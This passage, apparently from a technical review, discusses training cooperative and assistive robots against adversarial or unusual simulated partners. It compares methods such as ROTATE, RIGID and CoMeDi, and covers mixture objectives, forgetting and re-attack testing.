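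Sabotage has also misled researchers who were looking for variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which generates different partners by training agents to do well with their own teammates and badly with others. To discourage handshakes, it also rewards agents for cooperating after a mixed start, in which their usual teammate and another agent share control. When Lauffer and colleagues tried CoMeDi in a small Overcooked kitchen, its agents still blocked the plate dispenser when paired with strangers. They scored 220 with their own teammates and 2 with others. Agents trained with Lauffer and colleagues' method scored 240 in both cases, so CoMeDi's low scores came from blocking rather than different ways of cooking.

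Lauffer and colleagues require every adversary to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Under this rule, their search found an adversary that walked anticlockwise around the kitchen. The agent under attack expected others to walk clockwise, and its return fell from 240 to 4.6. This failure is useful because the agent could have avoided it by moving the other way.

Neither this rule nor ROTATE's competence requirement implies the other. A partner that is ideal for one teammate may still sabotage the task in states that teammate never reaches, and a competent partner need not be ideal for anyone. Competence seems the better requirement for human partners, because people rarely play perfectly with anybody.

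### How ROTATE closes the loophole

ROTATE measures regret and competence from states throughout the episode. It saves states that the partner reaches with the current robot and lets the best response take over from there. If the partner has permanently stopped cooperating, the best response also gets no reward. The regret from that state is zero and the partner loses its competence bonus, so it no longer benefits from refusing to cooperate.

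The method also does the reverse, starting the current robot from states that the partner reached with its best response. A partner then can't use the opening moves to identify which robot it is with. If the simulator can't restore a saved state, ROTATE swaps one robot policy for the other at a random point in the episode.

Write $p_R$ for the states that the partner visits with the current robot, $p_B$ for those it visits with its best response, and $U$ for an equal mixture of the two. The full objective is

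$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim U}[\mathrm{CR}(\pi_R,\pi_H,s)] + \lambda_1\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_R}[V^*(\pi_H,s)] + \lambda_2\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_B}[V^*(\pi_H,s)]$$

where the extra $s$ means that the return counts from state $s$ onwards. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ reward competence in the two sets of states. A second theorem gives a lower bound on competence over a weighted mixture of these states, and the bound rises as the weights increase in a fixed ratio. Because it covers only the average, a partner could still be useless in a few rarely visited states.

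Training then alternates between partner and robot:

1. Freeze the robot, and train a new partner together with its best response.
2. Add the partner to a population that contains all the earlier ones.
3. Continue training the robot with partners drawn at random from the whole population.

Keeping the old partners reduces the risk that the robot forgets how to work with them. Wang and colleagues draw all partners with equal probability because concentrating on the worst ones could waste training on regret that no single policy can remove.

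ROTATE tested its objective in a game where two players choose heads, tails or sabotage for up to five rounds. Matching choices earn 1 point and mismatched ones earn 0. If either player sabotages, both lose a point and the game ends. A partner that maximized regret only from the start of the game was almost certain to sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. Adding a competence bonus with a weight of 5 still left an average sabotage probability of 21 per cent. With ROTATE's objective, a weight of 3 on states reached with the current robot was enough to reduce that average to zero.

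### Results with unfamiliar partners

The main experiments used five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. For each task, Wang and colleagues assembled 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners, some trained and others programmed by hand. All the methods had the same amount of simulated experience. The table gives the average percentage of apples collected in Level-Based Foraging and the average return in Overcooked, where each delivered dish earns 20 points.

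| Task | ROTATE | Minimizing return | CoMeDi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 19.0 | 85.8 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 145.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 168.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 71.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 111.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 103.5 |

The comparison with minimizing return is the most informative because that method uses the same alternating procedure with a different goal for the partner. It did worst where agents depend on each other, as in Level-Based Foraging and Forced Coordination. It won only in Asymmetric Advantages, where each agent has everything it needs in its own half of the kitchen. A hostile partner can't stop the robot from working there, so the robot can still learn something. ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi was much smaller in three tasks.

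The methods were also tested with simulated people trained on recordings of human players. ROTATE scored between 0.61 and 0.87 relative to what two copies of the simulated person scored together. CoMeDi was slightly ahead in two kitchens but fell to 0.43 in Asymmetric Advantages, and minimizing return fell to 0.25 in Forced Coordination. ROTATE's main advantage here was avoiding very poor results.

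Removing parts of the method gave a less tidy picture:

- **Population.** Without the earlier partners, ROTATE did worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.
- **Regret throughout the episode.** Measuring regret only from the start, with no competence bonus, was worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the bonus narrowed the gap to full ROTATE in four of the six tasks. The case for checking later states therefore rests more on the sabotage game than on these benchmarks.
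- **Competence weights.** Higher weights tended to produce more helpful training partners, but these did not always train a better robot. Intermediate weights worked best in three tasks and high weights in the other three.

The researchers inspected the partners for Counter Circuit and found seven recognizable ways of working, such as passing onions over the counter or carrying them clockwise. They found no blocking. In Level-Based Foraging, however, 2 of the 30 partners had learned to do nothing, despite the competence bonus.

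The regret estimates are also fairly noisy. For five of the Counter Circuit partners, the team trained new best responses with twice the original budget. The average return barely changed, but returns with individual partners rose by as much as 23 points or fell by as much as 29. Regret in this kitchen usually peaked at 25 to 50 points, so errors of that size could easily change which partner seems most useful.

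### Naturalness, competence and regret

Naturalness, competence and regret are three different filters for choosing training cases. Naturalness, which RIGID estimates with a classifier, is about whether a person is likely to move that way. Competence, or *solvability* in work on driving, is about whether any robot could succeed. Regret is about how much the current robot could improve. A case can pass one filter and fail another, as these examples from the scratching task show:

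| Partner's behaviour | Likely? | Can anything be done? | Room to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the arm as in training | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Gets frightened and keeps the arm tucked away | Yes | No | No |
| Holds the arm in a strange but reachable position | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jerks the arm slightly, and the robot flails | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The jerk is the most valuable failure for training. Using RIGID, He and colleagues found it by searching for behavior that is natural but leads to low return. Their objective doesn't check whether the robot could have succeeded. It avoids the hidden arm only because the ordinary partner doesn't hide their arm. If ordinary partners sometimes did, RIGID could select a natural failure that teaches the robot nothing.

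Researchers working on self-driving cars made this distinction earlier. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) start with a recorded traffic scene and change the other vehicles' movements until one of them collides with the car under test. A model of real traffic penalizes unlikely movements. Its training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce, and the researchers relaxed it for the vehicles closest to colliding. A separate search then looks for a path that would have avoided the collision, and the team regards scenes with no such path as useless for training.

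Finding a path around one recorded collision does not prove that a robot could have avoided it, because a search that uses every vehicle's future position can produce a path that swerves before there is any visible reason to. A real driver or robot has to act on what it can observe, so a fair test of solvability should give the alternative policy the same observations as the current one.

Even cases that pass all three filters can be repetitive. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where two agents must meet at one of two landmarks. Partners who take different routes to the same landmark look varied, but the robot can handle all of them by going there too. To learn to follow its partner, it also needs to train with partners who go to the other landmark. Engineers choosing among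 many failures should look for ones that require different responses.

### People who cannot or will not cooperate

One objection to these filters is that real people are sometimes incompetent or obstructive. Someone may be too weak to lift an arm, or may push the robot away because they are frightened or confused. If engineers leave such people out of training, whether the robot behaves well with them depends largely on luck.

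Rahman and colleagues reply that a robot is unlikely to meet partners nobody could work with, and He and colleagues also consider purely adversarial people unlikely. This is reasonable for a cooking game but less convincing for a care robot, whose users need help because there are things they can't do.

Rahman and colleagues also point out that designers can lower the required return to include more partners. This works better for people with limited abilities, but it does not direct the search toward them. Suppose a weak person can reach a return of 4 with the best possible robot but gets only 1 with the current one. A required return of 8 excludes this person, even though the robot could improve a great deal. A required return of 4 includes them and allows a weight $\lambda$ as low as $4/6$, or about 0.67. At that weight, the weak person scores about 5.7 and the willing partner from the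 first example scores 14.7, so the search still chooses the willing partner. Engineers could instead fix the person's strength or range of movement in the simulator and run a separate search within those limits.

A robot needs a different reward to learn from obstruction. If only successful scratching counts, every policy earns the same reward with someone who refuses help. If withdrawing instead earns 0 and continuing to press against the person earns −5, a robot that keeps pressing has a regret of 5 and can learn to stop. Whether a failure is solvable therefore depends partly on what the designers count as success.

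Some partners who seem incompetent may have different preferences. A robot that gets more reward for working quickly, for example, may treat a person who prefers slow, gentle contact as a poor partner. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) allows partners to have slightly different reward functions, and stresses that training needs an estimate of how common each kind of partner is.

The robot could adapt to an individual's lasting limitations. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proposes using a completed task to estimate what a partner can do, then using that estimate to plan later tasks with the same person. This would help someone who can never lift their arm, but it is less useful at the first meeting or when a person suddenly refuses to cooperate.

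ROTATE's results can't settle the objection, because Wang and colleagues chose only competent partners for their main tests. Failures that are useless for training still belong in safety tests, because a robot that hits an uncooperative person has failed even if no robot could have scratched that person's itch.

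## Continued training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial partners

Once engineers have chosen which failures to train on, they have to decide how often to include them. Training on the failures too rarely does little to change the robot's behaviour, but if they crowd out ordinary practice, the robot may lose skills it already had.

### The mixture objective

The simplest arrangement is to draw a partner at random at the start of each episode. With probability $\varepsilon$, the adversarial share, the robot gets an adversarial partner, and otherwise it gets an ordinary one. Continued training then maximizes

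$$J_\varepsilon(\pi_R) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H\sim P_{\text{ord}}}\left[J(\pi_R,\pi_H)\right] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H\sim P_{\text{adv}}}\left[J(\pi_R,\pi_H)\right]$$

where $P_{\text{ord}}$ and $P_{\text{adv}}$ are the distributions of ordinary and adversarial partners.

Suppose the robot has two ways of approaching an arm. Action A is quick and earns a return of 1 with ordinary partners but 0 with adversarial ones. Action B is more careful and earns 0.9 with ordinary partners and 0.8 with adversarial ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of partners are adversarial, the average return is $1-\varepsilon$ for A and $0.9(1-\varepsilon)+0.8\varepsilon$ for B, so B is better when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/9$, or about 11 per cent.

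| Behaviour | Ordinary partner | Adversarial partner | Average at a 5% share | Average at a 15% share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Always B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.895 | 0.885 |
| A with ordinary partners, B with adversarial ones | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

If the robot has to use the same action with every partner, the best policy stays the same when 5 per cent of partners are adversarial but changes when 15 per cent are. In general, if the careful action lowers the return by $c$ with ordinary partners and raises it by $g$ with adversarial ones, it is better when the adversarial share $\varepsilon$ exceeds $c/(c+g)$. A small share is therefore enough when the careful action loses little with ordinary partners and prevents a serious failure with adversarial ones.

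This describes the best policy, which PPO may not find. A trained robot that almost always chooses A will rarely try B, so it may keep choosing A even at a 15 per cent share.

The adversarial share in training also need not match how often the robot meets such partners in use. If they made up 1 per cent of real encounters, A would average 0.99 and B only 0.899. Training with a 15 per cent share would then lower the average return in use. Engineers could still have good reason to do it, for instance if the reward understates the harm of hitting someone, but they should be aware of the loss in average return.

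The conflict disappears if the robot can tell from a partner's behaviour which kind it is. The policy in the last row of the table is the best at every share between 0 and 1, so the share affects only how much practice the robot gets with each kind of partner. Even if the robot mistook one kind for the other in a tenth of episodes, it would average about 0.95 at a 15 per cent share.

How much this training helps depends on what the robot can observe before it has to act. The scratching robot in He and colleagues' experiments uses a small feed-forward network, which has no memory of its own. That may be enough for an odd posture, which the person's joint positions show immediately, but it is less likely to be enough for a sudden jerk after normal movement.

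### Retraining on RIGID's failures

In the central experiment for an assistive robot, He and colleagues retrained a scratching policy and called the result *Robust GT*. They began with the ordinary PPO policy and traced its natural-adversarial frontier. They hand-picked the adversarial partners with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 that produced the lowest robot reward. They then continued training the existing policy, using these partners in 15 per cent of episodes and the original simulated person in the rest. If they kept the original batch size, each batch held 96 episodes, about 14 of them with an adversarial partner.

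The comparison also included population training with three simulated people, as well as PALM, the method from *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*. PALM was trained with itches anywhere on either arm and used a short history of each person's movements.

| Robot policy | Area under the frontier (lower is more robust) | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.630 | 1.0 |
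| Population training | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Robust GT | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Robust GT reduced the area by a quarter and still succeeded every time with the people it was meant to assist. Population training reduced the area by about 7 per cent, and its success rate fell by 17 percentage points. PALM did worse than ordinary PPO on both measures.

The result is encouraging, but the comparison favours Robust GT. He and colleagues call it an oracle method, and the same search that supplied its training cases was used to evaluate it. It also received extra training, starting from a policy that already succeeded every time. No control policy trained for the same extra time with only ordinary partners, or with unusual partners chosen at random, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional training alone.

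A policy could also become slightly slower or rougher and still have a success rate of 1.0, because success requires only 25 steps of contact. The average return with ordinary partners would be a more sensitive measure.

It is also unclear whether the team traced a new frontier after retraining. If they only replayed the old adversaries, an area of 0.473 would show little more than that the robot had learned its training cases. The paper presents a separate curve for each method, and a frontier by definition consists of adversaries trained against the policy in question. This implies that the team trained new adversaries against Robust GT, but He and colleagues never explicitly describe doing so.

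The curves are also harder to compare because the naturalness score depends partly on the robot's pose. If the team made new recordings of ordinary behaviour for each policy, the horizontal axis measures something slightly different for each one. If they reused the old recordings, changes in how Robust GT moves could lower the naturalness score of ordinary behaviour.

The experiment covers one task and one adversarial share, 15 per cent. He and colleagues say that engineers could train on the same mixture from scratch, but they report no results for this. They also give no error bars, although the area varies with the random seed. The 15 per cent share worked once, but there is no evidence that it is the best setting.

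### An earlier test in a competitive game

Retraining a policy against its own adversary predates RIGID. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried it in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The runner was already capable, having trained for hundreds of millions of time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The team froze the runner and trained a new blocker with PPO for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning.

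The adversarial blocker won 87 per cent of its games, compared with 48 per cent for the normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so an unfamiliar opponent alone was not enough to cause the failure. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99 per cent of the time. But this also made the runner much worse against the normal blocker, whose wins rose to 78 per cent.

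The team then continued training two versions of the runner, one against only the adversary and the other against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode. In both cases the adversary's win rate dropped to around 10 per cent. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner with mixed training kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

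This game has no draws, so the win rate of the runner with mixed training fell by 9 percentage points against the normal blocker and rose by about 77 against the adversary. By the formula above, it is the better runner overall if the adversary appears in more than $9/(9+77)$, or roughly a tenth, of its games. A real opponent could exploit the weakness every time, but in assistance tasks it matters more how often such behaviour occurs naturally.

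Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against each retrained version of the runner, and these adversaries won at least as often as the original one had. They also beat the original runner. But they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The team took this as a sign of partial progress, since retraining seemed to have removed the weakness that let a blocker win without contact. They suggested continually adding new opponents to the training pool.

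The mixed training preserved the runner's old skill much better than it protected the runner from new adversaries. Robust GT had a gentler test, since its adversaries had to move fairly naturally, its task was cooperative, and 85 per cent of its episodes were ordinary. Its perfect success rate fits the idea that more ordinary practice preserves more ordinary skill, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to the share of ordinary episodes.

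### Why start from a trained policy?

Continuing from an existing policy saves time, but it may also be what makes the training work at all. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied simulated robots that drive to a series of goals while an adversary interferes with their motor commands. They compared three procedures:

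- train an untrained robot and an untrained adversary together
- train an untrained robot against a trained adversary
- continue training a robot that could already do the task, against a trained adversary

Only the robot that could already drive became more robust. The researchers suspect that under a strong attack a robot has only bad episodes, which provide no useful learning signal. This is another form of the solvability problem. A better policy may exist, but an untrained robot will almost never earn a reward by chance, while a trained one succeeds often enough for PPO to reinforce the actions that help.

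Continued training reduced the number of times per episode that the adversary drove the robot to the wrong place from 10.82 to 6.04, and raised the number of correct goals reached under attack from 0.96 to 5.72. However, it also lowered the robot's score without any attack from 11.5 goals per episode to 9.44, a loss of 18 per cent. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and some policies did not become more robust at all. The adversary in these experiments acts on the robot's own motors, which is harsher and less realistic than the interference an unusual partner would cause.

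### Forgetting and how to limit it

Gleave and colleagues' first runner shows an extreme case of *forgetting*, the loss of earlier competence caused by training on new cases. Forgetting happens because the same network weights determine how the robot responds to every partner. An update that helps against an adversary can also worsen the robot's response to ordinary people, and when every training episode involves an adversary, there are no ordinary episodes to correct the mistake.

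PPO offers little protection against this. Episodes from the original training no longer affect the updates, and many small changes, each within PPO's limit, can add up to move the policy far from its starting point.

#### Replaying old cases

The most direct remedy is to keep training the robot with its old partners. For a robot that learns from recordings, this means storing some of the old data. In a simulator, engineers can save the ordinary partner's policy and run as many new episodes with it as they like. Robust GT keeps 85 per cent of its training episodes ordinary for this purpose, and ROTATE trains with a growing population of partners.

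Recent evidence on fine-tuned robot policies strongly supports replay, which means training on stored samples of old tasks while learning new ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Each policy learned ten tasks in a row by imitation, and the study measured how far its success rate on earlier tasks dropped, averaged over the sequence. On one set of tasks, the pretrained model GR00T N1.5 lost about 75 percentage points with plain sequential training, but less than one point when it also trained on stored samples amounting to about 20 per cent of the original data.

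Smaller policies without pretraining forgot more, losing 40 to 50 points when the researchers stored only 2 per cent of the old data, compared with 10 to 20 for the pretrained models. The scratching policy from He and colleagues has four layers and no large-scale pretraining, so it more closely resembles the smaller policies, but it can practise with the ordinary partner without any limit on stored data. The forgetting study also found that pretrained models could recover seemingly lost skills after a few more training steps, so a drop in performance does not always mean that the network must relearn the skill from the beginning.

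Learning ten different tasks is a harder test of memory than learning to scratch several people's arms, but mixing old and new data doesn't always work. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training one general vision-language model to control robots, using robot data alone, cut its score on a test of visual understanding from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent. Mixing in ordinary questions about pictures at a ratio of one to one did not prevent the drop. The two kinds of training may have interfered so badly because answering questions requires a very different output from moving an arm, whereas unusual and ordinary partners call for the same kind of output.

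#### Limiting how far the policy moves

Another remedy is to charge the robot for departing from its earlier behaviour. The objective then becomes

$$J_\varepsilon(\pi_R) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_R(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before continued training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions over actions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price. Unlike PPO's margin, this penalty always refers back to the original policy. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues with a model pretrained on videos of people playing Minecraft. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning made some progress at first and then collapsed, which they put down to forgetting.

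The penalty can hinder training with adversarial partners, because engineers want to change how the old policy responds to them. A sensible compromise would be to apply the penalty only in episodes with ordinary partners.

Engineers can also restrict changes to the network's weights. *Elastic weight consolidation* penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It helped little in the ten-task experiments. GR00T still lost about 77 points, and another pretrained model, Pi0, lost 61 instead of 70. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Leveraging Offline Supervision* reports that this reduced forgetting considerably in large robot models, both in earlier work and in its own experiments. It is less clear whether LoRA would help a network as small as the scratching robot's.

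A smaller learning rate makes each update smaller, which gives engineers more chances to notice a decline and stop. However, it slows useful learning as well as forgetting. He et al. trained their original policy with a learning rate of 0.00005, a sixth of the rate in Gleave et al.'s experiments. Gleave et al. searched for better retraining settings but got similar results, so they kept the ones they had.

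#### Forgetting earlier adversaries

If engineers repeat the training loop, the robot can also forget how to handle adversaries from earlier rounds. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) observed that fine-tuning image classifiers on a new type of attack weakened their defence against older ones.

One procedure in their comparison keeps all known attacks in the training mixture and chooses each one in proportion to the model's recent error on it. An attack comes up less often as the model's error on it falls, and more often if the error rises again. The researchers also added a penalty on the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the altered picture, which raised accuracy against the worst of several attacks by about 5.5 percentage points. The sampling rule would be easy to adapt to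 robots, but the penalty doesn't carry over directly, since an unusual partner may well require a different action.

### The cost to ordinary performance

Even if a robot forgets nothing, it may perform somewhat worse with ordinary partners because doing so earns more reward on the mixture as a whole, as with the choice of B in the worked example. More practice with ordinary partners can restore a forgotten skill, but it will not remove a compromise that scores better under the training objective.

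Early results in robot learning were discouraging. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, studied a mobile robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre and starts or stops in response to gestures. The training objective had two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{\tilde{x}\in D_j} \mathcal{L}(z_j, f(\tilde{x}))$$

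The first part is the average error $\mathcal{L}$ of the network $f$ on ordinary sensor readings $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$. The second part is its worst error within each of $k$ regions $D_j$ of possible readings, where the correct output is $z_j$. The weight $\lambda$ plays a similar role to the adversarial share.

The networks without adversarial training performed best in real-world conditions, but specially designed inputs could make the robots crash. The adversarially trained networks were immune to those inputs but drove significantly worse. Performance depended mainly on how strict the safety requirements were.

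Lechner and colleagues also looked at whether the additional errors affected single isolated inputs, one region of inputs or all inputs. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the average error would be at least as large outside the protected regions as inside them. A network could therefore become safe in the cases that engineers specified and worse in neighbouring ones. This is a reason to test an assistive robot with people who move a little like the adversarial partners, since an average over all ordinary partners could hide a decline with that group.

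A follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), tested newer training methods on driving, navigation and gesture recognition. These methods improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss in ordinary accuracy was still an order of magnitude larger than the gain in robustness.

These studies required the network to behave well for the worst reading in a whole region, which is stricter than Robust GT's mixture objective, an average over a handful of selected partners. The networks also learned from labelled examples, whereas a robot in reinforcement learning can discover a new way of acting that works for everyone. The older results are a good reason to measure ordinary performance carefully, but they don't show that training with unusual partners must reduce it.

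More recent work on driving suggests the opposite. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a car trained on gradually harder adversarial traffic also did well in ordinary recorded traffic. It completed 77 per cent of its route on average, compared with 67 per cent for a car trained with an earlier adversarial method, CAT, and it drove faster. Their collision rates were similar, at 0.16 and 0.18 respectively. Training in difficult traffic probably builds skills that are also useful in ordinary traffic, and if a new behaviour works better with both kinds of partner, there is no trade-off between them.

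### How large should the share be?

No experiment in the robot work described here varies the share of adversarial partners and measures both robustness and ordinary performance. The closest is *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which compares different rates of attack during the training of two simulated walking robots. These attacks corrupt what the robot observes, so no partner is involved. When the stored experience of one robot, HalfCheetah, came only from favourable situations, it scored highly in undisturbed conditions but was less robust. This matches the trade-off in the worked example, but it is only weak evidence about the best share for a robot that assists people.

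A more systematic comparison comes from language models. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They generated examples that the model got wrong, checked them with three other models and mixed them with the original training data in different proportions. With their full method, accuracy on three test sets changed as follows:

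| Training mixture | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before retraining | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| Adversarial examples only | 90.54% | 79.12% | 69.21% |
| 1 adversarial per original example | 90.78% | 80.43% | 69.37% |
| 2 per original example | 92.33% | 80.67% | 70.59% |
| 3 per original example | 92.41% | 80.89% | 69.81% |
| 4 per original example | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |

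The model first learned from SNLI, so the SNLI column is the best guide to ordinary performance. Training on adversarial examples alone did not reduce it, despite the team's concern about forgetting. The best mixture was 80 per cent adversarial, compared with 15 per cent in Robust GT. A share that works well in one setting may therefore work poorly in another, depending on how much the new cases differ from the ordinary ones and whether the same behaviour works for both. Most of the benefit in the table came from including any adversarial examples, and the exact proportion made a smaller difference.

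Robot researchers have had trouble finding good proportions too. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes mixing in old data as the most common effective way to preserve a model's general knowledge during robot training, but says that finding the right ratio takes many training runs and real-world tests.

Kazoom and colleagues score retrained models by taking the gain on a robustness test and subtracting penalties for any loss on ordinary data and for the number of adversarial examples used. An engineer could use the gain and the first penalty to compare robot policies trained with, say, 5, 15, 30 and 50 per cent adversarial partners. The robustness test would have to use new adversaries, because otherwise the policy trained with the largest share would look best simply from having practised most with the test cases.

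### Letting the worst case choose the weights

Instead of setting the share by hand, engineers can let the training procedure choose it. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis do this in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They give each training partner $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and solve

$$\max_{\pi_R}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,J(\pi_R,\pi_H^i)$$

The weights move towards the partners with whom the robot currently earns least, while the robot learns to do better under those weights. Training starts with equal weights. At each step, the algorithm estimates the robot's return with every partner, shifts some weight to the lower-scoring ones and updates the robot's policy. A second version replaces return with cooperative regret:

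$$\min_{\pi_R}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CR}(\pi_R,\pi_H^i)$$

The regret version is more expensive, because it needs an estimate of the best response to each partner, but it ignores the hopeless cases.

The two versions produce very different results in the example with actions A and B. Even the careful action has a lower return with the adversarial partner than with the ordinary one, so the return version puts 100 per cent of the weight on the adversarial partner and the robot always chooses B.

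For the regret version, suppose the robot chooses A with probability $p$ and cannot tell the partners apart. Its regret is $0.1(1-p)$ with the ordinary partner and $0.8p$ with the adversarial one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 1/9$. The weight on the adversarial partner also converges to $1/9$, the share at which A and B are equally good, so nobody has to choose that share in advance. The trained robot takes the quick action, A, in a ninth of cases and the careful action, B, in the rest.

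Putting all the weight on one partner can bring forgetting back. Villin and colleagues saw a version of this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. The return version put its weight on a partner who always betrayed, so the agent never learned how to play with one who cooperated. Its guaranteed score of 3 over three rounds was the highest of any method, but with some partners it scored 9 points less than it could have. The largest shortfall was 3.79 for the regret version and 4.97 for an agent trained with equal weights.

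The return version did better in a cooking game where each delivered dish earned 20 points. The team trained agents with ten partners and tested them with ten others in two kitchens. The partners differed in how much weight they gave the other player's reward and how strongly they avoided losses, and none was trained to make the agent fail.

| How the weights were set | Average return with new partners | Return in the worst pairing | Largest regret |
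|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Highest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal weights | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |

Both versions roughly doubled the return in the worst pairing. The gain in average return is harder to explain. Equal weights should maximize the average over the training partners, but the agent trained with them also had a lower average on those partners, at 209.7 compared with 266.9 for the return version. It had evidently not reached its optimum within the 40 million training steps. The shifting weights may have helped partly by directing practice to where the agent could still improve, and that advantage could shrink with longer training. The averages come from three runs per method, and the ranges for highest regret and equal weights overlap.

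The method also has a guarantee for partners who resemble those in training, but it weakens quickly as tasks get longer. If a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by at most $d$ in total, the worst return is at most $dT^2r_{\max}/2$ lower than in training, where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. The scratching task has 100 steps, so the bound is $5{,}000\,d\,r_{\max}$. If rewards can't be negative, the highest possible return is $100\,r_{\max}$, so the guarantee is useless once $d$ reaches 0.02.

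Adversarial partners would cause more problems for the return version than the cooking partners did. RIGID is designed to produce partners with whom the robot earns very little, so they would receive nearly all the weight, and any unsolvable case among them could dominate training. Villin and colleagues mention that someone with a rough idea of how common different partners are could keep the weights close to that estimate. For an assistive robot, a simple version would reserve a fixed majority of episodes for ordinary partners and divide the rest among the adversarial ones according to regret.

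## Whether a retrained policy withstands new adversaries

A robot that copes with the adversaries it trained on may only have learned to recognise them. Suppose an adversarial partner always jerks the robot's arm just before contact. The robot can learn to pause at that moment, but a jerk half a second later may still make it flail.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, measured this kind of overfitting in simulated robots that learn to move forward. Each robot trained alongside one adversary, which added small disturbances to its motor commands. The team repeated the training with different random seeds, then tested the robots against adversaries from other runs. The robots did well against their own adversaries but very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same goal and strength. Robots trained with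 three adversaries each generally coped with adversaries from other runs.

### Testing with a new attack

In a *re-attack*, engineers freeze the retrained policy and train a new adversary against it. The simplest measure is how often the new adversary makes the robot fail, or how far it lowers the robot's return. Engineers can also measure how much training the adversary needs, since a defence that forces it to train ten times as long helps even if the attacks still succeed. For an assistive robot, they can retrace the natural-adversarial frontier and compare the areas before and after retraining.

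Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give a formal definition of the attacker's cost. Adapted to a robot, it is

$$C_q(\pi_R) = \min_{A}\ \text{compute}(A)$$

where $A$ ranges over all training methods that produce an adversary able to make $\pi_R$ fail in at least a fraction $q$ of episodes. Nobody can try every method, so experiments only give an upper limit. A successful attack shows that the cost is no higher than what the attacker spent, but a failed attack may simply have stopped too soon. One Go adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

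The adversary's starting point also affects which attacks it finds. When Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of a known adversary, they sometimes found a new attack, while starting from the finished version led to variants of the old one. A careful re-attack should therefore include several runs, some starting from old adversaries and some from scratch. As a control, engineers should also attack a policy that received the same amount of extra training with ordinary partners only.

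In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) report that retraining made players in simulated contests more resilient to adversaries trained with other algorithms. That test would be a re-attack only if the adversaries had trained against the retrained players.

### Why retraining can go in circles

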